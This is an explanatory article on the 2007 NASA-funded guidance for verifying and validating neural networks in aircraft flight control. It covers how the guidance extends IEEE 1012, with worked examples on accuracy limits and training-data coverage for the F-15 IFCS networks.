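# NASA-funded guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks

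## Where the guidance came from and the ideas it rests on

*Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (2007) is a 134-page handbook by Laura Pullum, Brian Taylor and Marjorie Darrah for engineers who have to check software that contains a neural network. It supplements IEEE Std 1012-1998, which lists checking tasks for each stage of a software project. NASA needed such guidance because it had begun putting neural networks into the flight controls of a research aircraft, and no standard covered them. Its Independent Verification and Validation Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, hired the Institute for Scientific Research (ISR), in the same town, to work out how to check them. Before the guidance, the project produced a book of promising methods, Taylor (2005), *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, which has a 2006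 copyright date.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, give the hyperbolic tangent as the curve in one of NASA's aircraft networks: it is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ therefore produces

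y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

The structure of a network is the number of its neurons and how they are connected. Neurons between the inputs and the outputs form a hidden layer.

A training program sets a neural network's weights, rather than a person setting them by hand. In the most common kind of training, the developer collects examples, each a set of inputs with the correct output, and starts the network with random weights. The program repeatedly runs the examples through the network, measures the total error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Most such programs settle at a low point of the error near their starting weights, so different starting weights can lead to a different and better network. A network with a small error on the examples can still do badly on new inputs, for example because it has fitted the noise in the examples.

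After training, the developer may fix the weights permanently, producing a pre-trained network. An online learning network keeps changing while it is in use.

### Why nobody can trace the result to written requirements

A tester of ordinary software can take a requirement, such as that a warning must sound below 500 feet, and find the lines of code that implement it. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues use the example of a marine engine to explain how neural networks differ. To model the engine conventionally, an engineer works out the physics, writes the equations and programs them, in principle without needing an engine. An engineer using a network instead gathers measurements from a real engine and trains the network to reproduce the relationships in them. The program that runs the network is the same for any application. Only the weights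 are specific to the engine, and they are much harder for people to interpret than source code. Nabney and colleagues liken the training software to a compiler and the weights to machine code. On that analogy the data take the place of source code, and they argue that the data need the same control as other project documents.

Requirements are also a problem, because developers use neural networks mainly where no one can write down an efficient procedure in advance, so there is no precise functional specification at the start. Tracing requirements to code may therefore fail, since there may be neither an exact requirement nor a line of code that implements it.

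In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) write that neural networks fall outside the existing paradigms of software development and certification, and that one of the few checks in use is testing on data similar to the training data. Such testing is adequate for most purposes, but ISR's researchers thought it too weak for systems where a failure can kill someone.

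Even then, people disagreed about how alarming this was. Paven (1996) argued in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* that a network only looks like a black box at first sight and can be checked. Nabney and colleagues pointed out that the general-purpose code is small and can be certified in the ordinary way. They also thought statistical assessment might suit safety work rather well, since safety cases usually set a limit on the probability of failure. They added that conventional control engineers also rely on approximate models and generous margins. These points are fair, but they hold best for a network whose weights no longer change.

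### Verification, validation and the Fairmont facility

Verification checks that each stage of development meets the requirements set by the previous stage. Validation checks that the software does what its users need. Mackall and colleagues repeat the usual slogans, "build the product right" for verification and "build the right product" for validation. The NASA IV&V Facility's *Mapping Our Progress* (2003) adds that validation must also show that the software behaves as expected in anticipated events and does not behave unexpectedly in unanticipated ones. For a neural network, the second condition is much harder to show than the first, because a network returns an answer to any input, and nothing constrains that answer where the training data were sparse.

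Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is verification and validation by an organisation whose technical staff, management and funding are separate from the developer's. NASA created the Fairmont facility for this purpose after the 1986 Challenger disaster, its director told WV News in *NASA IV&V Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, turns 30*. The Goddard Space Flight Center took over the facility from NASA's Ames Research Center in July 2000. By 2003 the work involved 224 people, of whom 37 were civil servants and the rest contractors. The building is now named after Katherine Johnson, a West Virginian who was instrumental in the American space programme (West Virginia High Technology Foundation, 2019).

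### From the first attempts to the NASA contract

Others had tried to fit neural networks into software standards before this project. In *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, Broderick (1997) modified existing quality assurance standards, adding tools for evaluating a network at each phase of the life cycle. In Britain, the classification society Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial plant, commissioned guidelines from Aston University so that its ordinary software assessors could judge networks. The Aston group tried them on two real projects. One was Questar, a medical product that reads brain-wave recordings to detect sleep disorders. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, with 7,200 samples in one comparison, but had set their performance targets only at the end of the project. The assessors also found that Questar tended to label unfamiliar data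 as "wakefulness" and that the working system had no check for such data. The method could therefore find real faults, but its scope was narrow, and it did not cover two kinds of network that NASA's aircraft would need. Paven left out unsupervised networks, such as the Kohonen network, because Lloyd's Register's clients rarely used them, and left out neural controllers for lack of time.

On 1 February 2001, NASA issued a two-page entry in its *Lessons Learned* (2001) on the need for peer-reviewed research into software IV&V, with neural networks and expert systems as its examples. The ISR project followed soon after, and this timing is the only sign of a link between the two.

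By 2002 ISR had produced a literature review, *Toward Reliable Neural Network Software*. Darrah, Taylor and Skias cite it for the aims of the whole initiative in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, and say that NASA research grant NAG5-12069 paid for their own work. The publisher of the 2005 volume mentions a contract, but the grant and the contract probably refer to the same project, since the review's full title contains the phrase "Development of Methodologies for the Independent Verification of Neural Networks", which nearly matches the project title in the Facility's list for 2003. The Facility listed Brian Taylor as principal investigator and Markland Benson as contract manager. It placed the project among the research it sponsored itself, apart from the NASA-wide competition in which 30 of 116 proposals were chosen that year.

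In 2003, Taylor's team planned to study how the military trains and certifies human pilots, and to model a method for certifying adaptive flight controllers on that process. The team also planned a store of knowledge at Fairmont and a prototype test bed. The pilot idea was central to the plan but later faded, and no heading in the 2007 table of contents mentions pilots. The more ordinary engineering already under way in 2003 survived: extracting readable rules from a trained network, generating test cases automatically, visualising networks, choosing between them, and mapping IEEE 1012 and other procedures to tasks for neural networks.

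### Who did what

ISR appears under two names in the documents. In June 2002, Mackall and colleagues thank Brian Taylor and Van Casdorph of the "Institute for Software Research, Inc.". The institute's *Summary of Research Accomplishments* (2001) also uses that name, with an address in Fairmont and the telephone number 304 368-9300. In 2003 NASA printed the same number for Taylor at the Institute for Scientific Research. Darrah and colleagues also credit software documents from 2001 to the institute under its "Scientific" name. Judging by the matching people and telephone number, this was almost certainly one organisation that changed its name around 2002, though the evidence includes no announcement of the change.

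West Virginia University (WVU), in nearby Morgantown, was a partner and ran its own projects. Bojan Cukic led one on online learning networks. His team used Lyapunov's methods, which are mathematical tools for showing that a system returns to rest after a disturbance, and worked on a monitor to warn when learning drifted towards instability. A second WVU project aimed to develop a general theory of adaptive systems. Its researchers proposed to reason about the whole range of functions a system might compute, because the exact function would depend on data it had not yet seen. WVU also built the F-15 flight simulator whose data ISR used in its rule-extraction experiments.

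The guidance came from ISR. Taylor had been on ISR's research staff, and Darrah had written her rule-extraction paper there. By 2007 Darrah was at the West Virginia High Technology Consortium Foundation, and Pullum was at Lockheed Martin.

### The aircraft and its two kinds of network

The case study was the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), a NASA research project to keep an aircraft flyable after damage. If a rudder sticks or a control surface breaks off, the aircraft responds differently to its controls, and the software was meant to detect the change and compensate. NASA's Dryden and Ames centres, Boeing Phantom Works, ISR and WVU worked on the project. In a Dryden fact sheet, NASA lists verification and validation procedures among its objectives, along with flying the software. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards (extra control surfaces near the nose) and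 engine nozzles that could redirect thrust. The team could use this equipment to imitate a failed surface in flight without damaging the aircraft.

The first generation of the IFCS used neural networks to estimate stability and control derivatives. These are numbers that describe how much the forces and turning moments on an aircraft change when, for instance, its nose rises or a control surface moves. A flight computer can use them to work out how far to move each surface.

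A network pre-trained on a mathematical model of the aircraft supplied baseline values for the undamaged aircraft. Its weights stayed fixed in flight. The second kind, an online learning network called a Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS), received these baseline values along with estimates that other software derived from the aircraft's actual motion, and learned how the aircraft had changed.

A DCS works by dividing up the space of possible inputs. Each neuron stands at a point in that space, and its weights are the coordinates of the point. When an input v arrives, the program finds the nearest neuron and moves it a fraction ε of the way towards v:

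Δw = ε(v − w).

Neurons linked to the nearest one also move, by a separate fraction. The program then sets the link between the nearest and second-nearest neurons to its full strength of 1. It weakens other links by a constant factor and deletes any that fall below a threshold. It can also add neurons. The weights and structure in flight may therefore differ from those a tester examined on the ground, and Darrah and colleagues warned that this freedom to change could lead to sub-optimal or even erroneous solutions. The DCS is also related to the Kohonen network, one of the types that the Aston guidelines excluded.

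NASA flight-tested the network cautiously. In the first stage, according to Tech Briefs, the pre-trained network ran on live flight data, but its outputs went only to recording instruments. In another stage, it supplied derivatives to a working controller. Burken explains that the second generation of the IFCS adapted the controls without explicitly estimating derivatives. In 2006, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, its network learned in real time on the aircraft while the flight control system injected failures.

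ISR was involved in both developing and checking the IFCS. Taylor belonged to a team that developed the system and qualified it for flight, and ISR's researchers later compared the rules they extracted with ISR's own software requirements. Much of the experience behind the guidance therefore comes from a developer checking its own system, which is V&V but not IV&V as the Facility uses the term.

### A small network to check

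An invented network, far simpler than the IFCS, illustrates the checking tasks. Its four inputs are Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), altitude, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air, up or down) and sideslip (the same angle from side to side). One of the DCS networks that Darrah and colleagues studied had these inputs. The invented network has one hidden layer of h neurons, and its four outputs are derivatives of the pitching moment (the force that tips the nose up or down) with respect to angle of attack, canard deflection, tail deflection and pitch rate.

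With the inputs scaled to similar ranges as x₁ to x₄, output number k is

yₖ = cₖ + Σⱼ vₖⱼ tanh(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ),

where i runs over the four inputs and j over the h hidden neurons. Training sets the weights w and v and the constants b and c, and they stay fixed afterwards. Each hidden neuron needs four weights and a constant, and each output needs h weights and a constant, which makes 9h + 4 numbers in all. With ten hidden neurons that is 94.

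Suppose a requirement states that the fourth output must be negative at every permitted flight condition, so that the aircraft resists pitching instead of amplifying it. No single one of the network's 94 numbers implements that requirement. An engineer who alters one input weight to correct the fourth output at high speed will normally also change the other three outputs, as well as the outputs at low speed. The requirement can sometimes still be guaranteed. Because tanh always stays between −1 and 1, the fourth output can never exceed c₄ plus the sum of the absolute values of its ten weights. If that total is negative, the requirement holds for every input. Usually the total is positive even in a network that behaves well, and the engineer has to look for other evidence.

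## How the guidance extends the IEEE 1012 life cycle

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE Std 1012-1998 in July 1998. This edition defined the verification and validation (V&V) work itself, whereas the 1986 edition had only prescribed the contents of a V&V plan (IEEE, 2005). It also introduced levels of importance, with a minimum set of tasks for each (IEEE, 1998). Pullum, Taylor and Darrah kept this structure for the 2007 guidance and added advice specific to neural networks.

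### The processes, tasks and levels of IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012 divides the work into three layers. A process is a broad part of a project's life, such as development. It contains activities, such as design, and each activity contains tasks, such as analysing hazards. Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill (1996), in *Reference Information for the Software Verification and Validation Process*, took the same layers from ISO/IEC 12207, the international standard for software life cycles.

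The IEEE 1012 life cycle has six processes. Management means planning the checks and revising the plan as the project changes. In acquisition, the buyer states a need, invites bids and accepts the product. Supply covers the seller's work from the bid to delivery. Development runs from requirements to installation, operation is the use of the finished system, and maintenance is any later change to it.

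Most of the tasks fall under development, which has six activities: concept, requirements, design, implementation, test, and installation and checkout. In the 2004 edition, which IEEE (2005) describes as making minor changes to the 1998 text, the design activity has thirteen tasks, while the entire supply process has two. One of the thirteen design tasks, security analysis, was not yet compulsory in 1998. Traceability analysis, which neural networks make difficult, appears under concept, requirements and design.

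Each task has required inputs, a description of the work with criteria for judging it, and required outputs. For example, a reviewer evaluating software requirements judges whether the requirements document is correct, consistent, complete, accurate, readable and testable, then writes a report. Anything that departs from expectations goes into an anomaly report.

The integrity level of the software decides which tasks are compulsory. IEEE offers a scheme of four levels and lets a project substitute its own:

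- Level 4: a failure would have grave consequences, such as loss of life, and nothing can mitigate them.
- Level 3: a failure could cause permanent injury or wreck the mission, but at least partial mitigation is possible.
- Level 2: the consequences are minor and fully mitigable.
- Level 1: the consequences are negligible.

A higher level requires more tasks and more thorough work on each. At level 4, an analyst might document hazards formally and consider the failure of every module, while at level 3 the analyst might consider only significant failures and note them informally during a design review.

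A tool that generates or translates code, such as an optimising compiler, must have the same level as the software it affects. If a training program counts as a kind of compiler, as Nabney and colleagues suggested, a level 4 network needs a training program checked to level 4, even though that program runs only on the ground.

### How ISR looked for the gaps

ISR's team found gaps by mapping four kinds of document onto one another: V&V standards, guidance on how to run the process, earlier research on neural networks, and the IFCS project's own papers. This comparison can reveal tasks in the standard for which an engineer with a trained network may have no usable method, such as traceability analysis, as well as research methods with no obvious task in the standard, such as rule extraction. The IFCS papers could then show what engineers on a real project had done at the same point.

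The publisher of Taylor's 2005 volume promised a comprehensive follow-up guide aligned with the IEEE standard. ISR wrote a guidance document in 2005, which grew into the 2007 book. The mapping was a sensible way to start, but it could reveal only the gaps that showed up in the chosen documents. It would probably have missed a problem peculiar to a kind of network that neither the IFCS team nor the published researchers had used.

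The book's layout follows from this method. Chapter 2 covers thirteen subjects that cut across the life cycle, including hazard analysis, requirements, a modified life cycle and configuration management. Chapter 3 goes through management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance, in the standard's order. According to the publisher, Pullum and her co-authors considered every process, activity and task in IEEE 1012 and arranged the book so that readers could use it as a cross-reference to the standard. Engineers who look up a part of the standard this way can turn to chapter 2 for the techniques.

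### The 2002 NASA report and its successor

NASA's Dryden and Ames centres had already tried something similar. Mackall and colleagues, with help from ISR staff, organised their 2002 report around IEEE/EIA 12207, the American version of the international life-cycle standard, and listed IEEE 1012-1998 only as further reading.

IEEE 1012 and ISO/IEC 12207 overlap a good deal. ISO/IEC 12207, *Information technology* (1995), covers an entire software project and treats verification and validation as two of eight supporting processes, alongside processes like documentation and audits. IEEE 1012 covers only verification and validation and applies them at every stage. An IEEE supplement (1998) matches the terms and processes of IEEE 1012 with those of a companion to 12207, so a team could switch from one standard to the other without discarding its work.

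Mackall and colleagues divided verification into seven parts: contract, process, requirements, design, code, integration and documentation. They added little on contracts, where suppliers of adaptive systems follow the ordinary rules. Under process, they wanted the project team to include neural network experts and engineers experienced in testing safety-critical systems. Most of their additions concern requirements and design. The table lists some of these beside the IEEE 1012 development activities. The match is approximate because the two standards divide the work differently.

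| IEEE 1012 activity | Additions for a neural network in Mackall and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Concept | A specification of the network among the system requirements; its connections to other systems |
| Requirements | Type of network, learning algorithm, inputs and outputs, acceptable errors, training sets |
| Design | Output ranges, scaling of inputs, sensitivity to small input changes, rules for stopping training |
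| Implementation | Tests of the network's code, module by module |
| Test | Failed or inaccurate sensors, worst-case timing, evaluation by pilots |
| Installation and checkout | For a network reused from an earlier project, proof that loading did not alter its weights |

The guidance describes four test beds for validation, ranging from a simulation on an ordinary workstation to the aircraft itself. It advises engineers to do as much as possible on the cheapest one, and to move up to the next only after significant testing on the one below it.

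Some of the report's entries give a tester something definite to do, but others are closer to reminders. For example, its advice for verifying that training has adjusted the weights properly is to "consider how weights should be adjusted to minimize error." Johann Schumann (spelled "Schumman" on the title page) acknowledged this in an appendix, writing that no standard methods existed even for pre-trained networks and that he was offering starting points rather than solutions.

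The larger omission by Mackall and colleagues was the period after delivery, as they had no heading for operation or maintenance. They concentrated on pre-trained networks and included only what they then knew about the DCS. Leaving out this period may be tolerable for a pre-trained network, but an online learning network changes during it. The 2007 guidance has a section on each process, which is probably the clearest gain from following IEEE 1012.

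A revised draft of the NASA report, version 1.2, followed on 31 March 2003. Its title included the phrase "adaptive neural networks", and Taylor, who had been thanked in the earlier version, was now an author alongside Mackall. Since Taylor, an ISR researcher, worked on both lines of guidance, the 2007 book very likely owes something to the Dryden work.

### Hazards that come from a network

IEEE 1012 already required hazard analysis, but the usual method is hard to apply to neural networks. An analyst normally works through a program part by part, asking what would happen if each part failed. If the sixth hidden neuron in the invented network were wrong, the only answer would be that everything would shift a little. General schemes for assessing software risk existed when ISR's researchers took up the question, but none was specific to neural networks and some did not apply to them at all.

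Looking for failures is more productive when it starts with the network's inputs and outputs. An input may be wrong, the weights may differ from those the engineers tested, or an output may be out of range or late. Mackall and colleagues wanted failure tests for every input, including sensor readings that are wrong but within tolerance. They also described clipping, in which the software replaces any output beyond a set limit with that limit. A clipped output can still be wrong, so they advised testing the clipped points and the points around them.

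A safeguard can also introduce a hazard. The report includes a sample specification for the F-15's pre-trained network, which was trained for altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet. Before the network runs, the software changes any altitude below 5,000 feet to 5,000. This keeps the network from extrapolating below its training range, but it also means that an aircraft at 2,000 feet receives the derivatives for 5,000, and the specification does not mention a warning. According to the same document, the data also exclude the landing configuration. Safety therefore depends on limiting when the network may be used and on someone enforcing that limit.

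### Requirements for a function that is learned

Engineers can write requirements for a neural network that testers can check directly, even though training sets the network's weights. The sample specification, for example, requires the network to run at about 40 cycles a second on the aircraft's processor, fit into 512 kilobytes of permanent memory, and keep its errors within stated limits.

Other entries in the specification are design decisions. They require a multilayer network with a hyperbolic tangent curve, and training by the Levenberg-Marquardt method, a standard procedure for reducing error. A tester can confirm that the developers followed these decisions but would learn almost nothing about whether the aircraft is safe.

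Parts of the specification also read as though they were written after the network existed, describing in the past tense how the designers trained it and what trouble they had. A requirement that records what the developers achieved cannot be used to check whether they achieved enough. Nearly every "shall" is also followed by empty brackets, apparently meant for a requirement number. Both problems are understandable, since the specification is only a sample and the network was already a legacy item.

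Ordinary software V&V may not catch an incorrect system requirement. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that it only traces the software requirements back to the system requirements and does not verify that the latter are correct. IEEE (1998) took a somewhat wider view and called for assessing the software in the context of its system, including hardware, operators and environment. A neural network needs this wider assessment because the important requirement is usually a number, and only someone who understands the aircraft can judge whether that number is right.

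### A life cycle that goes round in a loop

Mackall and colleagues compared designing a neural network to building a series of prototypes, whereas textbook software projects move from requirements to design, code and tests. Developers train the network on increasingly complex data until they reach the smallest error with the fewest weights, then freeze the weights and test the network on separate data. They usually choose its structure by watching how the error falls during training, either starting small and adding neurons or starting large and removing them.

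Suppose the hypothetical network fails its accuracy test with ten hidden neurons, so the developers try fifteen. The network now has 139 parameters instead of 94, and all of them are new. The design document and every test result are out of date. A bug fix in conventional software might leave most of the program, and most of the evidence about it, unchanged.

IEEE 1012 can partly accommodate the repeated design and training of neural networks. IEEE describes the standard as compatible with all life-cycle models, expects later findings to reopen earlier tasks, and has V&V managers decide which tasks to repeat. But the standard has no natural boundary between design and implementation for neural networks, because training determines both the details of the design and the numbers the aircraft will use. Repeating every compulsory task on each of thirty trial networks would be wasteful, while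 checking only the last one would hide how the developers chose it. A modified life cycle has to state when the repetition ends and the full checks begin, and what the developers must record before then.

### Keeping track of data, weights and settings

Configuration management is the practice of recording which version of each item belongs to which version of the product. For ordinary software, the items are mainly source code and documents. Pullum and her co-authors included a separate section on the training and design of neural networks under configuration management.

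To reproduce a network exactly, an engineer needs the training data, the scaling of the inputs, the starting weights, the training program and its settings, and the rule for stopping. Without the starting weights, retraining may produce a different network, and the old test results would not apply to it.

A network's final weights do not fully determine its outputs. The F-15's pre-trained network existed in Ada, in C for two operating systems, and in two modelling packages, Matlab and Simulink. It also used a digital approximation to the hyperbolic tangent. If two versions approximate the curve differently, the same weights give slightly different outputs, so testers should record which version produced each result. Mackall and colleagues also suggested that projects store the graphics viewer with the graphs they keep as evidence, so that people can still open the graphs years later.

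The sample specification shows what happens when the limits of individual networks are not recorded. Some of the F-15's networks had large errors, or grew too large, in parts of the flight envelope (the permitted combinations of speed, altitude and angle of attack), so the designers shrank the envelope for those networks. According to a bracketed note, no data exist on which networks these were. Anyone reusing them would know that some of the 26 derivatives had a narrower range of validity but could not find out which.

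An online learning network such as the DCS has no final set of weights to file. Engineers can control its starting state and learning program, and they can log its state during flight. The log helps to explain an incident afterwards, but it cannot show before take-off what state the network will be in an hour later.

### One requirement from hazard to evidence

The accuracy limit for the F-15's derivatives illustrates the whole scheme. The hazard is that the network outputs a wrong derivative, the flight computer moves a control surface by the wrong amount, and the aircraft becomes unstable. Integrity level 3 may be defensible if the pilot can switch to a conventional controller in time; otherwise, the level is 4.

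The system requirement is that the outputs be accurate enough to keep the aircraft stable throughout the envelope. The software requirement sets a maximum error of 15% and an average error below 5%. The sample specification states these limits differently in two places. One gives them as percentages of the variable's range and applies the 5% limit to the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), which is never smaller than the average size of the error. The other doesn't mention the range and applies the 5% limit to the average error.

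The wording matters more than it may seem to. Take the fourth output of the invented network, which must be negative. Suppose its true value runs from −30 to −2 over the envelope. The range is 28, and 15% of that is 4.2. Where the true value is −2, the network may return +2.2 and still pass. The flight computer would then treat an aircraft that damps its own pitching as one that amplifies it. If m is the smallest size of the derivative and M the largest, the accuracy limit protects the sign only when

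0.15(M − m) < m,

which means that M must be less than about 7.7 times m. Had the 15% referred to the true value at each point, the sign could never change.

The F-15 data suggest that this is a practical worry. Mackall and colleagues printed fifteen rows of training data for one coefficient of the vertical force. The values run from −0.0071 to 0.0073, so the permitted error, 15% of the range, is about 0.0022. That is nearly six times the smallest nonzero magnitude, 0.00037. The range of the complete data set is at least as wide.

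Mackall and colleagues suggested basing the 15% limit on a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary the gains in the flight controller, see when the aircraft stops flying acceptably, and work back to the largest tolerable error. They added that accuracy must be greater near the speed of sound, where gains can change rapidly, but the sample specification sets one limit for all speeds.

The specification next requires tests on data that differ from the training data and cover the entire range of every input. The tester compares the largest and average errors with the limits. Engineers then check in simulation whether the aircraft tolerates errors. They shift each of the eight inputs at two flight conditions, moving the angle of attack, for example, by up to 2° either way in quarter-degree steps. In a separate study, they increase each of three important derivatives, two for pitching and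 one for yawing, by 100% or reduce it by 50%. The flying qualities must stay acceptable throughout. This is the best evidence in the chain because it connects numerical error with the behaviour of the aircraft, but the separate study covers only three derivatives and doesn't test what happens if a derivative has the wrong sign.

Finally, the project files the evidence in the reports IEEE 1012 requires, which are a report for the task, a report for each anomaly and an entry in the final V&V report. For a network, the record should also identify the weights, the data and the version of the code, and preferably the flight condition at which the worst error occurred. A largest error of 14% can be more serious in the middle of the envelope than near a point where the derivative is close to zero, because even a small absolute error there is a large percentage of the derivative.

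### Whether a task list is the right form

There were good practical reasons to build on IEEE 1012. V&V engineers already knew how to plan, price and report such work, and NASA already applied its ordinary software standards to adaptive systems, with extra attention to the network. A separate method for neural networks would have needed its own terms, and the network is only one part of an otherwise conventional system. Years later, Pullum still held in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that the broad definitions of V&V do not change when a system contains AI, although the work needs more than conventional approaches.

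IEEE states that carrying out the standard's tasks does not automatically prevent loss of life or mission failure. This is true of all software, but the problem is worse for neural networks. The standard calls for more tasks and greater rigour as the danger increases, but where nobody has a working method, as with tracing a requirement to one of 94 weights, extra rigour adds little except paperwork. IEEE also lets a project adapt the minimum tasks when its technology merges or removes development steps. Network developers need that freedom, but they could also use it to drop the hardest checks.

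The main alternative is a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. In a thesis at Aston University, Fischer (1997) examined how to build one for neural network software, but left out unsupervised and recurrent networks as notoriously difficult. A safety case for the F-15 would have to explain why an error of 15% leaves the aircraft stable, and its writer would soon have to consider signs. Someone working through a task list could sign off every item without giving that explanation, after finding that the requirement was testable, the test data were independent and the largest error was 14%.

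IEEE 1012 does include hazard analysis, and a good analyst would raise the same question there. But the standard relies on the analyst's skill to raise it, whereas a safety case is incomplete until someone answers it. The 2007 guidance therefore makes most sense as a way to ensure that a project leaves nothing out, alongside a separate argument for why the results are good enough.

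## Checking that the training data are adequate

A tester needs to know the correct output to apply an accuracy limit, and for a trained network that comes from data. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training examples replace the written functional specification that an ordinary component would have. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Engineers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, which means that the correct output for an input between two neighbouring examples should lie between their outputs.

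A data review therefore looks for wrong examples and for places where the examples are too sparse to support that assumption. The 2007 guidance by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah has a section on this, "Training Set Analysis". The 2002 NASA report describes such a review for the IFCS. Mackall and colleagues had an unusual advantage because the correct outputs for the F-15's pre-trained network came from an existing aerodynamic database. A detailed simulation of the aircraft could generate as many examples as the developers wanted.

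The 2002 report lists many checks but rarely assigns them to anyone. The National Academies want the V&V team to be separate from the people who write the requirements and build the network. The table shows one workable division of labour that follows this advice.

| Check | Who does it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Source and accuracy | The developer documents the source; a subject specialist compares samples with the original measurements | Description of the data, with known faults |
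| Input ranges | V&V engineer | Smallest and largest value of each input beside the permitted limits |
| Combinations of inputs | V&V engineer | Count of filled and empty regions, with a reason for each exclusion |
| Gaps between points | V&V engineer and subject specialist | Plots, and an explanation or anomaly report for each jump |
| Rare and failure conditions | The hazard analyst names them; the V&V engineer counts the examples | Number of examples and largest error for each condition |
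| Scaling | The V&V engineer repeats the developer's calculation | Scaling limits and units, filed with the weights |
| Separation of data sets | The V&V team keeps the test data | List of the examples in each set, with the date of first use |

### Sources and ranges

The sample specification for the F-15 names the source database and calls for 34 training sets, each with three to five inputs and between about 500 and 100,000 records. A reviewer can compare those records with the database, but a match shows only that the developers copied them correctly. Any error in the underlying wind-tunnel measurements still passes into the network.

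The reviewer must also check whether an input is missing. Mackall and colleagues point out that during landing, flap setting and landing gear position matter as well as Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. If the data mix flaps-up and flaps-down records without identifying them, the training program receives two different answers for what looks like the same condition, and the network learns to give an answer between them that is wrong for both.

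The range limits for the training data can depend on assumptions about other parts of the aircraft. For example, the F-15's canards can deflect to +15°, but the training data stop at +5° because the normal control schedule never moves them further. That is reasonable for an undamaged aircraft, but if a fault drove a canard to 12°, the software would pass 5° to the network. Someone also has to revisit the limit whenever the schedule changes.

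The same specification makes another assumption that a list of minimum and maximum values would miss. Before the network runs, the software removes the signs of sideslip and rudder deflection, and several of the networks take both inputs. An undamaged aircraft is symmetrical, so left sideslip with left rudder should mirror right sideslip with right rudder. But removing each sign separately also merges these cases with left sideslip and right rudder, which symmetry alone does not justify. There may be a good aerodynamic reason, but the specification does not give one.

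### Combinations of inputs

Aviation already has a strict measure of test coverage, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue that this measure doesn't suit neural networks, where the input matters more than the code. The same few lines of code run whether an input is common or rare, so tests can exercise all the code without checking the response to a rare input. Kuhn and colleagues add that accidents involve several conditions at once, which is a good reason to count combinations of inputs as well as single ones.

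Dividing the range of each of the invented network's four inputs into ten equal bands gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 cells. Suppose the developers have 5,000 samples, drawn uniformly and independently. One sample misses a particular cell with probability 0.9999, so the expected share of cells that at least one sample reaches is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

About 6,100 cells stay empty. Checking one input at a time would not reveal this, since every band of every input would hold about 500 samples. Checking pairs would not reveal it either, since each combination of a Mach band and an altitude band, for example, would hold about 50. Even with three inputs, more than 99% of the band combinations would contain at least one sample. In the extreme case, ten samples can cover every band of every input but only ten of the 10,000 cells, if the first sample lies in the lowest band of all four inputs,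 the next in the second-lowest band of all four, and so on.

The number of cells multiplies by ten with each new input.

| Inputs | Cells | Share that 5,000 samples reach | Samples needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.3% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 39% | about 30,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4.9% | about 300,000 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.005% | about 300 million |

The F-15's pre-trained network had eight inputs in all, but its designers split it into smaller networks with three to five inputs each, which made it feasible to cover each network's input space with training data. For a five-input network, 100,000 records on a regular grid could put one record in every cell.

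Some cells describe impossible flight conditions, such as Mach 0.2 at 50,000 feet, and the analyst should remove them from the count and record why. Real data are also rarely uniform, because flight recordings cluster around ordinary flying and wind-tunnel data lie on a grid. The choice of ten bands is arbitrary too, and a coverage figure means little without a justification for the width of the bands. With five bands per input, the same 5,000 samples would reach 99.97% of 625 cells, while with twenty bands they would reach about 3% of 160,000.

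### Gaps and jumps in the wind-tunnel data

Wind-tunnel engineers measure at chosen angles, and the values in between come from interpolation. Mackall and colleagues wanted testers to check this interpolation for gaps, then run the network between the data points to check that its curve has no unexpected jumps. They also advised checking the whole boundary of the data, or a sufficient sample of it, not just the corners and midpoints. The tester moves an input in small steps, divides each change in output by the change in input, and checks how this slope varies. A jump appears as a very steep slope over one step, and a kink as a sudden change in slope. Mackall and colleagues set no limit on how large a change is acceptable.

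Simple arithmetic shows that six of the fifteen rows of training data in the report add no information, because they lie on straight lines between their neighbours. At Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4°, the coefficient is 0.00093 at 5° of sideslip and −0.004445 at 10°. The value at 7.5° is −0.001758, which is halfway between them. The rows for 2° and 12.5° also lie on straight lines between their neighbours, and the same is true of all three rows at an angle of attack of −2°. The underlying values seem to be 5° apart, with linear interpolation between them.

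The sample test data have the same weakness, even though most of the rows are at different angles from the training data. At 6.25° of sideslip, the test value is −0.000415, while the midpoint of the training values at 5° and 7.5° is −0.000414. Other test rows follow the same pattern. Testing on these rows can show that the network reproduces the interpolation, but not that the interpolation matches the aircraft. If the real coefficient departed from the interpolated values at 7°, neither set would include the departure. The printed rows are a tiny sample of the full data, so the rest may not have this problem, but a reviewer could check them in the same way.

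The training rows also contain a kink at 5° of sideslip, where the coefficient stops rising by about 0.0002 per degree and starts falling by about 0.0011 per degree. An aerodynamicist would have to judge whether this is real or a result of widely spaced measurements. A network of tanh neurons produces a smooth curve and will tend to round off the corner, so a tester should look for large errors there. Some rows also have sideslips of 12.5° to 20°, although the software limits sideslip to 10° before the network runs. That discrepancy deserves an anomaly report even if it is harmless.

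### Rare and failure conditions

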